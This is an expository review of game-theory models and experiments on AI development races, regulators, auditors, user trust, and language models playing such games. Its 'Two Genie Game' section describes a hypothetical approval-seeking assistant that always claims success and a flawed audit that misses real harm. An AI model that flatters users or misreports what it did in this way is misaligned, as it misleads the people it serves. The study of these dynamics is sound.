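In the models so far, every developer has been equally likely to race or copy any other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places AS and AU developers on networks. Each developer races all its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and sometimes copies a neighbour by the Fermi rule, with β = 1.

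They compared a well-mixed population of 100, a square lattice of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, and *scale-free* networks of 1,000. In a scale-free network, most developers have only a few links, while a few *hubs* have very many. These networks also averaged four links per developer, so they differed from the lattice mainly in how unequally the links were distributed.

The lattice and a version of it with eight neighbours made almost no difference. On scale-free networks, unsafe development was markedly less common in much of the dilemma zone, especially when a developer's neighbours also tended to race each other. In these clustered networks, the improvement was clear at disaster probabilities of 0.5 and 0.65. The network didn't help near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation would still be necessary.

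A likely explanation is that hubs' earnings depend on what their neighbours learn from them. Suppose a hub has 40 rivals and the disaster probability is 0.5. If the hub is unsafe and its rivals are safe, it expects to earn 75 per round from each race, or 3,000 in total. Its rivals copy it because it is successful, and its earnings fall to 1,500. A safe hub whose rivals copy it earns 2,000. Safe hubs with safe neighbours therefore earn more than unsafe hubs with unsafe neighbours, so other developers copy them.

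Inequality of connections helps in this model only if well-connected developers also earn far more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results became nearly the same as in a well-mixed population. The benefit therefore requires a hub to win a separate prize from each rival it beats. That could describe a company competing in 40 markets, but not 40 companies competing to be first to a single technology.

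### A few developers who are always safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, whatever they earned, starting with those that had the most links (the hubs). In short races with p_r = 0.5, unsafe development fell sharply once the hubs were committed to safety. Adding developers with a medium number of links had a smaller effect, which soon levelled off. When the researchers instead started with these medium-linked developers and ended with the largest hubs, safety didn't rise as sharply. In a well-mixed population, committing 10% of developers to safety had very little effect on the rest.

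At p_r = 0.1, where the model favours risk-taking, committed hubs reduced unsafe development much more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a few such hubs could make short races safer with little loss of innovation, even if nobody knows the risk.

In long races of a million steps, by contrast, making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. With a detection probability of 0.6, safety is better for developers when the probability of disaster, p_r, is above 0.22. The hub had this effect at p_r = 0.3, where it is an improvement, but also at p_r = 0.1, where it counts as over-regulation in the model.

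Outside support for committed developers reduced unsafe development surprisingly little beyond the effect of commitment alone. The researchers made a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, then either sped them up or gave them payoffs so high that neighbours would always want to copy them. The experiment assumes that a committed hub keeps all its connections however many races it loses, but a real company that kept losing might lose its investors and staff.

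### What depends on knowing the risk and the speed advantage

In all three extensions, unsafe development in a short race becomes less common in at least part of the dilemma zone, but safe developers can't achieve this just by being safe unconditionally. They need a way to deny unsafe rivals the prize, a way to identify those rivals before the race, or a network position from which many others will copy their behaviour. None of these conclusions depends on knowing the exact values of p_r and s.

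The right size of a measure does depend on those values. A sanction strong enough for s = 1.5 would leave an unsafe developer in the lead at s = 3. The rewards and detection rates needed also change with p_r and s, and so does whether a sanction is excessive. For committed hubs, the length of the race also matters.

Pledges come closest to working without this knowledge, but they rely on developers to find out whether safety pays. In the model, developers learn this over many races by copying whoever earned more, which they can't do if the first disaster ends the competition. They also consider only their own losses when deciding whether to sign. With s = 1.5, they prefer not to sign whenever the disaster probability is below 33%, even if harm to outsiders makes safety better for society at much lower probabilities. In that case, a voluntary pledge avoids over-regulation but fails to prevent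 most of the harmful risk-taking.

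## How do users, auditors and regulators change what developers do?

In the race models, developers can sell unsafe products as easily as safe ones, and regulators follow fixed rules. But in practice users can refuse a product, and regulators and auditors must consider their own budgets. Some models therefore treat users, developers and regulators as separate populations whose members copy only others in the same population, like the growers and inspectors in the inspection game.

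### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study a game between one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either adopts the developer's AI product, which the paper calls trust, or doesn't. The developer makes the product safe or unsafe. The regulator either enforces the safety rules or doesn't, which saves it the expense. The model has many regulators, which could be private audit firms working for a government.

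The next table shows the payoffs when the user adopts the product, with the paper's usual numbers. A safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one 4e, where e is negative if unsafe AI does the user more harm than good. Each adoption also gives the developer and the regulator 4 each. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the regulator's payoff by another 0.5 and the developer's by 1.5.

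| Developer / regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe / enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| safe / doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| unsafe / enforces | 4e | 2.5 | 3 |
| unsafe / doesn't enforce | 4e | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay their 0.5.

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce. Compared with the alternative,

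- adopting gains a user 4(y + e(1 − y)),
- being safe gains a developer 1.5xz − 0.5,
- enforcing gains a regulator −0.5 − 0.5x(1 − y).

Each share follows its own replicator equation, such as y′ = y(1 − y)(1.5xz − 0.5) for developers. The last expression in the list is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing whatever the others do. Once xz falls below one third, developers start abandoning safety. Raising the fine doesn't help, because regulators no longer impose it. Users then keep adopting unsafe products if e is positive and stop adopting if it is negative. At e = −0.1, they stop once fewer than 9% of developers are safe.

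The collapse starts with the regulators because they receive 4 from adoption whether or not they enforce. Alalawi and colleagues tried two ways of changing this, the first of which is a government reward for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. With a reward of 2, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of the products in use are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. If everyone adopts, this is the inspection game again, and violation and enforcement rise and fall in the same endless cycle. If unsafe AI is harmful, users may abandon AI altogether, and regulators then have nobody to catch.

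The second is *conditional trust*, under which users know each regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces. A regulator that doesn't enforce now loses the income from adoption, and enforcing gains it

4x − 0.5 − 0.5x(1 − y)

If all developers are safe, this is positive once more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt. The state in which all users adopt, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce is then stable, because anyone who deviates is worse off.

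The opposite state, with no adoption, safety or enforcement, is still a rest point, but populations can drift out of it. As long as no regulator enforces, conditional users behave exactly like users who never adopt, so their number can grow by chance. Once all users are conditional, a regulator that starts enforcing earns 3 more than the others, and a developer that then becomes safe earns 1 more. With 100 members in each group, β = 0.1, e = −0.1 and no reward for catching anyone, the populations spend more than 99.9% of the time in the safe state, according to the fixation formula. Without conditional trust, they spend 96% of the time in the state with no adoption, safety or enforcement.

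Conditional trust fails if enforcement costs regulators more than they gain from adoption, because they would then rather lose users than enforce the rules. Alalawi and colleagues show this with an enforcement cost of 5, which might apply when AI systems are hard to test. If unsafe AI would still have been of some use (e above zero), conditional users are worse off than trusting users because they go without it.

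The result also depends on where regulators get their money. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing when users leave, so conditional trust would give it no reason to enforce. A regulator whose income rises with adoption could be tempted to approve products that it should reject, but the model leaves this out. The model also assumes that users learn regulators' reputations for free and without error, although in practice someone has to find out how well a regulator works.

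### Who informs the users?

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against a product. A commentator can investigate, at a cost of c_I, and will then be right. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation improves a commentator's reputation by b_I and an incorrect one damages it by c_w. If a share f of users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

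c_I < f·p_w(b_I + c_w)

Suppose everyone follows recommendations, those made without investigating are wrong half the time, and the reward for being right (b_I) and the penalty for being wrong (c_w) are both 1. Investigating is worth 1 to a commentator, so commentators do it if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. At a cost of 5, they would investigate only if the reward for being right exceeded 9. If only half the users follow recommendations, these incentives shrink by half.

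Commentators can also influence developers by investigating them, because their readers then buy only safe products. With the payoffs from the first table and no enforcement, developers do better by being safe once more than an eighth of commentators investigate them. Balabanova and colleagues describe this as a form of soft regulation that can replace official regulation. In the model it does, because regulators no longer gain anything by enforcing and so they stop. Product safety then depends entirely on commentators, and disappears if investigating becomes too expensive for them.

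If commentators investigate regulators instead, they provide the information users need to trust conditionally, but only fines keep developers acting safely. Full safety is then stable if investigating is worthwhile for commentators, enforcement costs less than adoption brings in, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

The model keeps p_w fixed, which probably makes investigation look more durable than it is. When nearly all products are safe, a commentator who praises everything is almost always right. Investigating would then stop being worthwhile once it had made most products safe, much as inspectors lose interest when violations are rare.

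### How should governments pay auditors?

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private auditors to show they meet those targets. Bova and colleagues added such auditors to the race model. A thorough auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and makes it continue at half the speed of a safe one. A superficial auditor detects nothing but earns 1 more than a thorough one, because it saves on staff and tools. The government can't tell the two apart in advance.

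In the model, companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. They can therefore be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a thorough auditor. The next table shows how much more a thorough auditor earns than a superficial one under three ways of paying auditors, each with a payment of 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Flat fee | Bounty for each unsafe company caught | Fee withdrawn if the auditor missed an unsafe company |
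|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| always unsafe | −1 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| safe only under a thorough auditor | −1 | −1 | +0.2 |

A flat fee goes to both kinds of auditor, so it doesn't make thoroughness more attractive. A bounty doesn't sustain thoroughness either, although it looks more efficient because the government pays only when an auditor catches an unsafe company. Companies behave well when a thorough auditor is watching, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. It then checks less thoroughly, and the companies become unsafe again. A bounty above 1.67 would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but not against those that adapt.

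Bova and colleagues recommend the third scheme, which they call *vigilant incentives*. The auditor always receives its fee, but the government takes it back on discovering that the auditor missed something. This pays auditors for deterrence, including when there is nothing left to detect. When companies adapt to their auditor, thoroughness pays if the fee exceeds

1 / (1 − p_l²)

Here 1 is the extra cost of being thorough and p_l is a superficial auditor's detection rate. If p_l is zero, as in the example, any fee above 1 is enough.

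Alalawi and colleagues found that rewarding regulators for catching violators produces a mixture of safe and unsafe development, while Bova and colleagues found that such a reward has almost no effect. The difference probably comes from what developers know. In the first model, developers respond to how common enforcement is among all regulators, so a newly strict regulator catches some of them before they adapt. In the second, each company knows how good its own auditor is before it acts, so a thorough auditor never catches a violation.

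Vigilant incentives depend on the same assumption. If companies couldn't judge their auditor, they would act no more safely under a thorough one, and the first two rows of the table would apply. It is somewhat odd that companies can see an auditor's quality when the government that pays for the audits can't.

The scheme also assumes that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company that an auditor missed. If it discovers them only with probability d, a superficial auditor keeps its fee the rest of the time, so the fee has to exceed 1/d instead of 1. The fee must therefore exceed 2 if the government finds half the missed cases, and 5 if it finds a fifth. As Bova and colleagues stress, governments still have to examine AI systems themselves even when private auditors do so too.

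Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that always detects 60% of unsafe companies. The regulator removes the dilemma zone, whereas auditors sometimes become lax and let unsafe development return. But the regulator also punishes companies in the innovation zone, where auditors mostly aren't thorough because their clients would be unsafe anyway. Bova and colleagues count the auditors' leniency there as an advantage of the market, but it is one only if the innovation zone is real.

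### Trust as fewer checks

In all these models, trusting a product simply means adopting it. But someone who uses an AI system every day also has to decide how often to check its work. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often, like the trust-based players in repeated games with costly checks. Their game lasts ten rounds in the main examples, and the developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Users have five strategies:

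- always adopt, without checking,
- never adopt,
- tit-for-tat: adopt, check every round and stop if the product was unsafe,
- trust after evidence: play tit-for-tat, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time,
- distrust after evidence: play tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time whether the product has improved.

With a safe developer, tit-for-tat requires ten checks and trust after evidence an average of 4.75. Regulation takes the form of a fixed fine for unsafe developers. For very large populations, Bashir and colleagues proved when each uniform outcome is stable, and only three ever are:

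| Outcome | Stable if |
|---|---|
| nobody adopts, products are unsafe | unsafe products harm users |
| everyone adopts without checking, products are unsafe | unsafe products still benefit users, and the fine is below the cost of safety |
| everyone adopts without checking, products are safe | the fine is above the cost of safety |

If unsafe products are harmful and the fine is high enough, both the first and the last outcome are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on the starting mix. The last outcome can survive without any checks by users because developers in the model pay the fine even if no user notices that a product is unsafe. If regulators relied on users' complaints, developers could easily exploit a population of users who never checked.

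The cost of checking doesn't appear in any of these conditions, but it affects which outcome the populations reach and what happens when the fine is too low. In the simulations, safety costs a developer 0.5 per round, the fine is only 0.1 and each adoption earns 4. A safe developer makes 3.5 per round. An unsafe one makes 3.9 per round from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 from users who check and leave after the first of ten rounds. A developer therefore earns more by being safe if more than about 11% of adopters check, even though the fine alone is far too small to make safety worthwhile.

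But when all developers are safe, users who check do slightly worse than those who don't, so their share declines until there are too few to deter unsafe development. When each check reduced a user's payoff only a little, this decline was slow, and developers stayed safe throughout the simulation. With a reduction of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. With a reduction of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe and adoption collapsed.

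Random exploration helps because it keeps some users checking developers. Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by Q-learning. When they tried a random action 1% of the time, almost all developers ended up unsafe once a check cost 2. When they did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should both punish unsafe development and make checks cheap, for example through standard documentation and independent evaluations. In their model, a high enough fine can work alone, but cheap checks provide some protection when the fine is too low.

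### When users choose between two assistants

Safer products also have to compete with more pleasing ones. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) imagines a village with two genies. One always claims to have granted the wish and tries to leave the villager satisfied. It represents an AI assistant whose training rewards approval. The other checks each possible response for harm to the villager and everyone else, and may ask questions, change the wish or refuse it. Villagers exchange experiences and copy each other by the Fermi rule.

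A user's view of the audited assistant depends on four things. The following values come from one of Lewis-Sandy's main examples, in units of how much users overrate the approval-seeking assistant at first:

- The audited assistant is worth 0.1 less to the user personally.
- It causes less harm to others, which users value at 1.
- Users overrate the approval-seeking assistant by 1, and shared experience can correct 0.8 of this.
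- Users underrate the audited assistant by 0.3, and shared experience can correct all of it.

The audited assistant therefore seems worse by 0.4 at first (−0.1 + 1 − 1 − 0.3), but better by 0.7 once everyone has learned from others' experience.

Let X be the share of people who use the audited assistant. Each person starts taking shared experience into account when X passes a personal threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the perceived advantage of the audited assistant is

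1.1X − 0.4

This is zero at X = 36%, the *critical adoption level*. Below it, people drift back to the approval-seeking assistant, and above it the audited one very probably takes over. The game is a stag hunt because the audited assistant becomes more attractive as more people use it. Lewis-Sandy derives the general formula for the critical level and applies it to several distributions in which some people need a lot of evidence.

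The spread of the audited assistant depends heavily on how much users care about harm to others. If they ignored that harm, the assistant's perceived advantage would be 1.1X − 1.4, which is negative at every level of adoption, so it would never spread.

### How large can the community be?

As in other stag hunts, a takeover becomes exponentially harder as the population grows. Lewis-Sandy adds a shared resource, such as computing power, attention or patience, that every request uses up and nothing replenishes. The audited assistant has to take over before this resource runs out, so the community can't be too large.

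In the example with evenly spread thresholds and β = 1, the paper's condition guarantees that the audited assistant takes over a community of 100 people in time, on average, if the resource lasts for about 430,000 occasions on which someone tries that assistant at random. For 200 people the number is about 1.2 billion, and a larger community also uses up the resource faster. If the community has more than 1/(½ − X*) people, where X* is the critical adoption level, the audited assistant is sure to be more likely to replace the other assistant than to be replaced by it. In this example, that lower limit is eight people.

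These figures refer to the *effective* size of the community, meaning the number of people who form their opinions independently. A million users who all repeat the same few reviews could count as a small community.

Lewis-Sandy checked the algebra and the results for finite communities in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The approximations for how long a takeover takes remain explicit hypotheses. The proof also starts from assumptions about people that no proof checker can test:

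- Users eventually notice when an assistant has misled them, and they tell others.
- The community never forgets past harm, and its record of harm becomes convincing before the resource runs out.
- Everyone hears a representative sample of experiences.
- Taking each adoption level X together with its mirror image 1 − X, the audited assistant's perceived advantages at least make up for its disadvantages.

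The upper limit on community size depends most on the assumption that the resource only runs down. Without that assumption, larger communities would wait longer but could still switch. The calculation also assumes that people try the assistant one at a time, so a company could avoid most of the wait by persuading many people to switch at once.

### When the audit measures the wrong thing

The audited assistant can always grant a request as asked or refuse it, and it picks whichever response scores best. By its own measure, it therefore never does more harm than the approval-seeking assistant. But the community may measure harm differently. Suppose the audit counts only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. If switching to the audited assistant reduces the harm from deceit by 1 and increases the harm from greed by 2, the audit records an improvement of 1, but total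 harm to the community rises by 1.

Lewis-Sandy treats the two sets of weights as arrows and calculates how far apart they can point before such a loss becomes possible. The tangent of this critical angle is the improvement the audit measures divided by the size of the change it ignores. In the example, the tangent is 1/2, so the critical angle is 27 degrees. The angle between "only deceit" and "deceit and greed equally" is 45 degrees, so such a loss is possible.

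A bad audit doesn't always spread. If the assistant brings the community no benefit, people adopt it only if it is much more useful to them personally. With evenly spread thresholds, it needs a personal advantage above 0.75 to be favoured, and Lewis-Sandy gives 0.79 to 0.85 for four other distributions. With a smaller advantage, people stay with the approval-seeking assistant, whose failures remain visible. The dangerous case is an assistant that users find very helpful and that passes every audit, but harms the community in a way nobody is measuring.

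Once everyone has adopted such an assistant, the population in the model can't switch back. The record of harm that made people switch grows only while some people use the approval-seeking assistant, and nobody can copy a choice that no one is making any more. Even someone who tried the old assistant at random would probably be talked out of it. This lock-in arises partly because the model leaves out new competitors, regulators and developers who might revise the audit.

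### Language models in the regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the user, developer and regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' game. They used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which newer models have long since surpassed. In each game, all three players ran on the same model and chose without communicating.

In single-round games with conditional trust and cheap enforcement, theory predicts that users will adopt AI, developers will build it safely and regulators will enforce the rules. GPT-4o mostly made these choices, but Mistral Large chose the opposite in all three roles. When enforcement was expensive, Mistral Large's choices matched the predicted breakdown, while GPT-4o was more trusting and compliant than predicted. Without conditional trust, users played by GPT-4o usually refused to adopt AI, even in some cases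 where unsafe AI would have benefited them.

Mistral Large's choice under cheap enforcement departs less from the theory than it seems to. When no player cooperates, none of the three can gain by cooperating alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The populations in the theory leave it by drifting for a long time, which a single round doesn't allow. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperated less at first and then recovered.

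Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with commentators as a fourth player. As predicted, commentators investigated when a good reputation was valuable enough, and developers mostly acted safely when commentators investigated them. But when commentators investigated regulators, the regulators mostly failed to enforce, contrary to the theory's prediction.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combined the payoffs with attitudes to regulation from their training data. GPT-4o and Mistral Large often disagreed when given identical payoffs, so the results are better evidence about these particular models than about how users, companies or regulators would behave.

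## Do people and language models behave in a race as the models predict?

In the race models, developers copy rivals who earn more and rarely change strategy for any other reason. This is hard to observe in companies, so researchers have tested parts of the theory on students, paid volunteers and language models.

### Do people copy success?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the theory. They divided 400 students into groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a 4-by-4 grid and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with all four at once, for 25 rounds. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the students saw what each neighbour had done and earned.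 Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, and the computer reshuffled them each round in the other ten.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of early choices matched the rule "do whatever the highest earner in your neighbourhood did, counting yourself". But with only two options, flipping a coin would match that rule half the time. In Traulsen and colleagues' model of the data, students at first choose at random 76% of the time and imitate only 24%. Imitation rises to about 70% by the end, but cooperation had declined by then, and a defector surrounded by defectors counts as an imitator just by continuing to defect.

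Exploration is easiest to measure when a student had nobody different to copy. Defectors whose neighbours had all defected switched to cooperating 25% of the time. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defecting 28% of the time, though this figure comes from only 45 cases. Both rates are far above the limit of about 2% that the rule of thumb for rare mutation, 1/(Z ln Z), gives for a population of Z = 16.

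Some of these switches probably had a purpose. Traulsen and colleagues point out that a cooperator among cooperators may be tempted to defect before someone else does. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) offers another explanation. In its simulations of this game, random changes of strategy raised average payoffs over the 25 rounds, so people might explore less in games without this benefit.

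Payoffs also affected whether students switched strategy. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to the cases in which a student had a neighbour with the other strategy to copy, and got β = 1.20, with payoffs in euros. At that value, a student switches 77% of the time if the best-earning such neighbour made €1 more than the student, and 35% of the time if that neighbour made 50 cents less.

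However, a payoff gap usually comes with other things a student can see, such as several defecting neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same students' decisions. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, described the resulting evidence for imitation as borderline, so they ran an experiment in which some players couldn't see what others earned.

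In a similar game, 144 people played 50 rounds, again in groups of 16 on a grid. Eighty saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and 64 saw only the moves. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds in both versions, so the overall level gives no evidence of imitation. According to a regression, people who earned as much as their neighbours switched moves about 29% of the time in either version, but people who earned 10 points less switched 35% of the time if they couldn't see earnings and 44% if they could.

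The extra nine percentage points are fairly direct evidence that seeing others succeed changes what people do. Grujić and Lenaerts concede that people may be reacting emotionally to inequality instead of deliberately copying, but for the models only the switching matters. A bigger concern is that the study's regression treats each person's 50 decisions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

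People in network experiments also respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated, but mainly if they just cooperated themselves. Those who just defected mostly keep defecting whatever their neighbours did. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count five experiments that show this *moody conditional cooperation* and look for a way of learning that could produce it. They simulate players who follow rules of this form and adjust them by the Fermi rule, other kinds of imitation, best response or reinforcement learning.

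Under imitation, usually only one version of the rule survived, and it differed from run to run. The level of cooperation also depended on the network, which it doesn't in the large experiments with people. Under reinforcement learning, the simulated players repeated actions that had met their expectations and avoided those that hadn't. Only this process reproduced the human pattern, with about 30% cooperation on every network. These results are evidence against imitation as the source of people's conditional habits, but people with such habits could still sometimes copy a successful neighbour's move.

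### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the race itself in an experiment with 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom completed it. Each participant played a company in a single race against one other participant. A SAFE move advanced the company by 1 step and an UNSAFE move by 1.5. The payoffs in each round were those of the original race model without detection.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser got no prize but was certain to keep its payoffs from the rounds.

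Two players who are always safe each expect 59 units in this game. Two who are always unsafe each expect 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose UNSAFE less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. People chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%, and their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing about how they raced.

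The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and people in it chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways. In the 10% group, 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The effect of the maximum risk was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble.

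Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain people's choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's UNSAFE move as after a SAFE one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

This ranking depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, a player's own last move is the strongest predictor, and people tend to switch away from UNSAFE after choosing it. The effect of the rival's last move falls just short of statistical significance. It isn't obvious which regression is better. Separate baselines account for the possibility that some pairs were bolder than others, but they may also absorb some of the rival's effect, because two people who keep answering each other's UNSAFE moves also look like a bold pair.

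The effect of falling behind is also less general than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing UNSAFE. After playing UNSAFE themselves, players were slightly more likely to play it again if they were ahead. The effect of being behind after a safe round is statistically significant only if the regression also accounts for how the player opened the race.

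The researchers' most detailed regression leaves most of what people did unexplained. It scores 0.04 on their measure of fit, for which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent.

### Starting unsafe and then copying

Many participants opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival, which none of the three strategies in the original race model does. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth, *conditionally antisocial safe* (CAS), which starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's last move. It differs from CS only in its opening, but that is enough to change who wins:

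- **Against AS**, CAS is unsafe once and safe from then on, so it always wins by half a step.
- **Against CS**, the two take turns being unsafe, like two tit-for-tat players after a mistake. CAS wins if the number of rounds is odd and ties if it is even.
- **Against AU or another CAS**, it is unsafe in every round.

Unconditional safety is never stable once CAS is available. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a CAS player who races an AS player for nine rounds has a 10% chance of losing everything, because it is unsafe in only one round. Its expected payoff is 99 units, compared with 59 for each player when two AS players race each other.

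At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the stable strategies are AU and CAS, and a population playing either one always acts unsafely. At 90%, only CS is stable, and everyone acts safely.

The result at 90% depends partly on the rule that only winners can suffer a setback. A CS player who meets AU falls half a step behind in the first round, plays unsafe from then on and always loses. That player still keeps about 17 units without any risk, while two AU players expect only 7 each, so CS can displace AU. If losers also bore the risk of their own unsafe moves, CS would expect about 3 units against AU, and a population of AU players would also be stable. The payoffs in the original race model protect CS in a similar way.

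### How much does the fit show?

Fernández Domingos and Han derived predictions by simulating a population whose members copy each other by the Fermi rule. Their reference version has strong selection (β = 2) and a 2% mutation rate. The table compares people's choices with that version's predictions, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), and with what the model implies if payoffs have no effect.

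| Maximum risk | People's UNSAFE choices | Model with β = 2 | Model with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% | 50% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% | 50% |

The reference version's predictions are far off at every level of risk. They are worst at 90%, where it predicts almost complete safety although people were as unsafe as at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a much better fit by fixing the mutation rate at 5% and lowering β to 0.01, and they conclude that the model captures the qualitative pattern.

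That agreement is weak evidence of imitation, because a model without any selection already comes close. Swapping SAFE and UNSAFE turns AS into AU and CS into CAS, so exactly half of all moves are unsafe when payoffs have no effect. People chose UNSAFE 6 to 14 percentage points more often than that. With β near zero, the model is already close to the data, so payoffs need only a slight effect to make it fit. Many other theories in which people choose nearly at random, with a mild preference for UNSAFE, would fit about as well.

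Weak selection can be realistic. One unit was worth 2 pence, so a β of 0.01 per unit equals 0.5 per pound, which is the same order of magnitude as the 1.2 per euro that Traulsen and colleagues measured. With β = 2 per unit, people would have a 99% chance of copying someone who earned 5 pence more.

People in the experiment also couldn't imitate others in the way the model assumes. Each person took part in one race with one rival, so nobody could see which strategies had succeeded in other races and adopt one. Someone who switched to UNSAFE after their rival did may have been retaliating, trying to keep up, or copying a move that had just earned more. A better test would let people run many races and show them how others had done.

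### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models, each with 60 recorded plays, to the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

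Pham and colleagues also give rates over whole races at each level of risk for the five OpenAI and Google models:

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, in line with the evolutionary model, but none came near the drop to 1.9% that it predicts. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to risk.

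Claude Opus 5 switched sharply from unsafe to safe play as the risk rose, but at a different risk level from the evolutionary model. It was unsafe in practically every round at 10% risk and practically none at 90%. If it played equally often at each level, its average of 33% unsafe play means it was also nearly always safe at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts 98% unsafe play. Two always-unsafe players have a slightly higher expected payoff than two always-safe ones at 10% risk and a much lower one at 60%, so Claude Opus 5 mostly did what was better for the pair. This doesn't show that it reasoned about the pair's payoff. Playing against copies of itself made the result easier to reach, because both sides tended to make the same choice.

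Populations with similar average rates of unsafe moves can still play differently. Pham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each population to predict its next move from five facts about the race, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total contribution for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average rate of unsafe moves is within two points of the human rate. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe less than half as often as people, but the rival's last move accounted for 51% of its total, close to the human figure.

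### Less variety within each model

Pham and colleagues also grouped the first five rounds of all 760 plays by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time, and nearly all plays by the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both beginning with mutual safety. By contrast, about half of GPT-5.4-nano's plays fitted none of the eleven.

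The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models because the human data come from 340 people, while each model's data come from repeated runs of one system. It would be fairer to compare a model with one person who plays 60 times. The larger human sample was also more likely to include every pattern. The result is still a good reason not to use many copies of one model in place of a varied population.

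In a separate test, Pham and colleagues used a short description in the prompt to give the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, however, had almost no relation to how they played.

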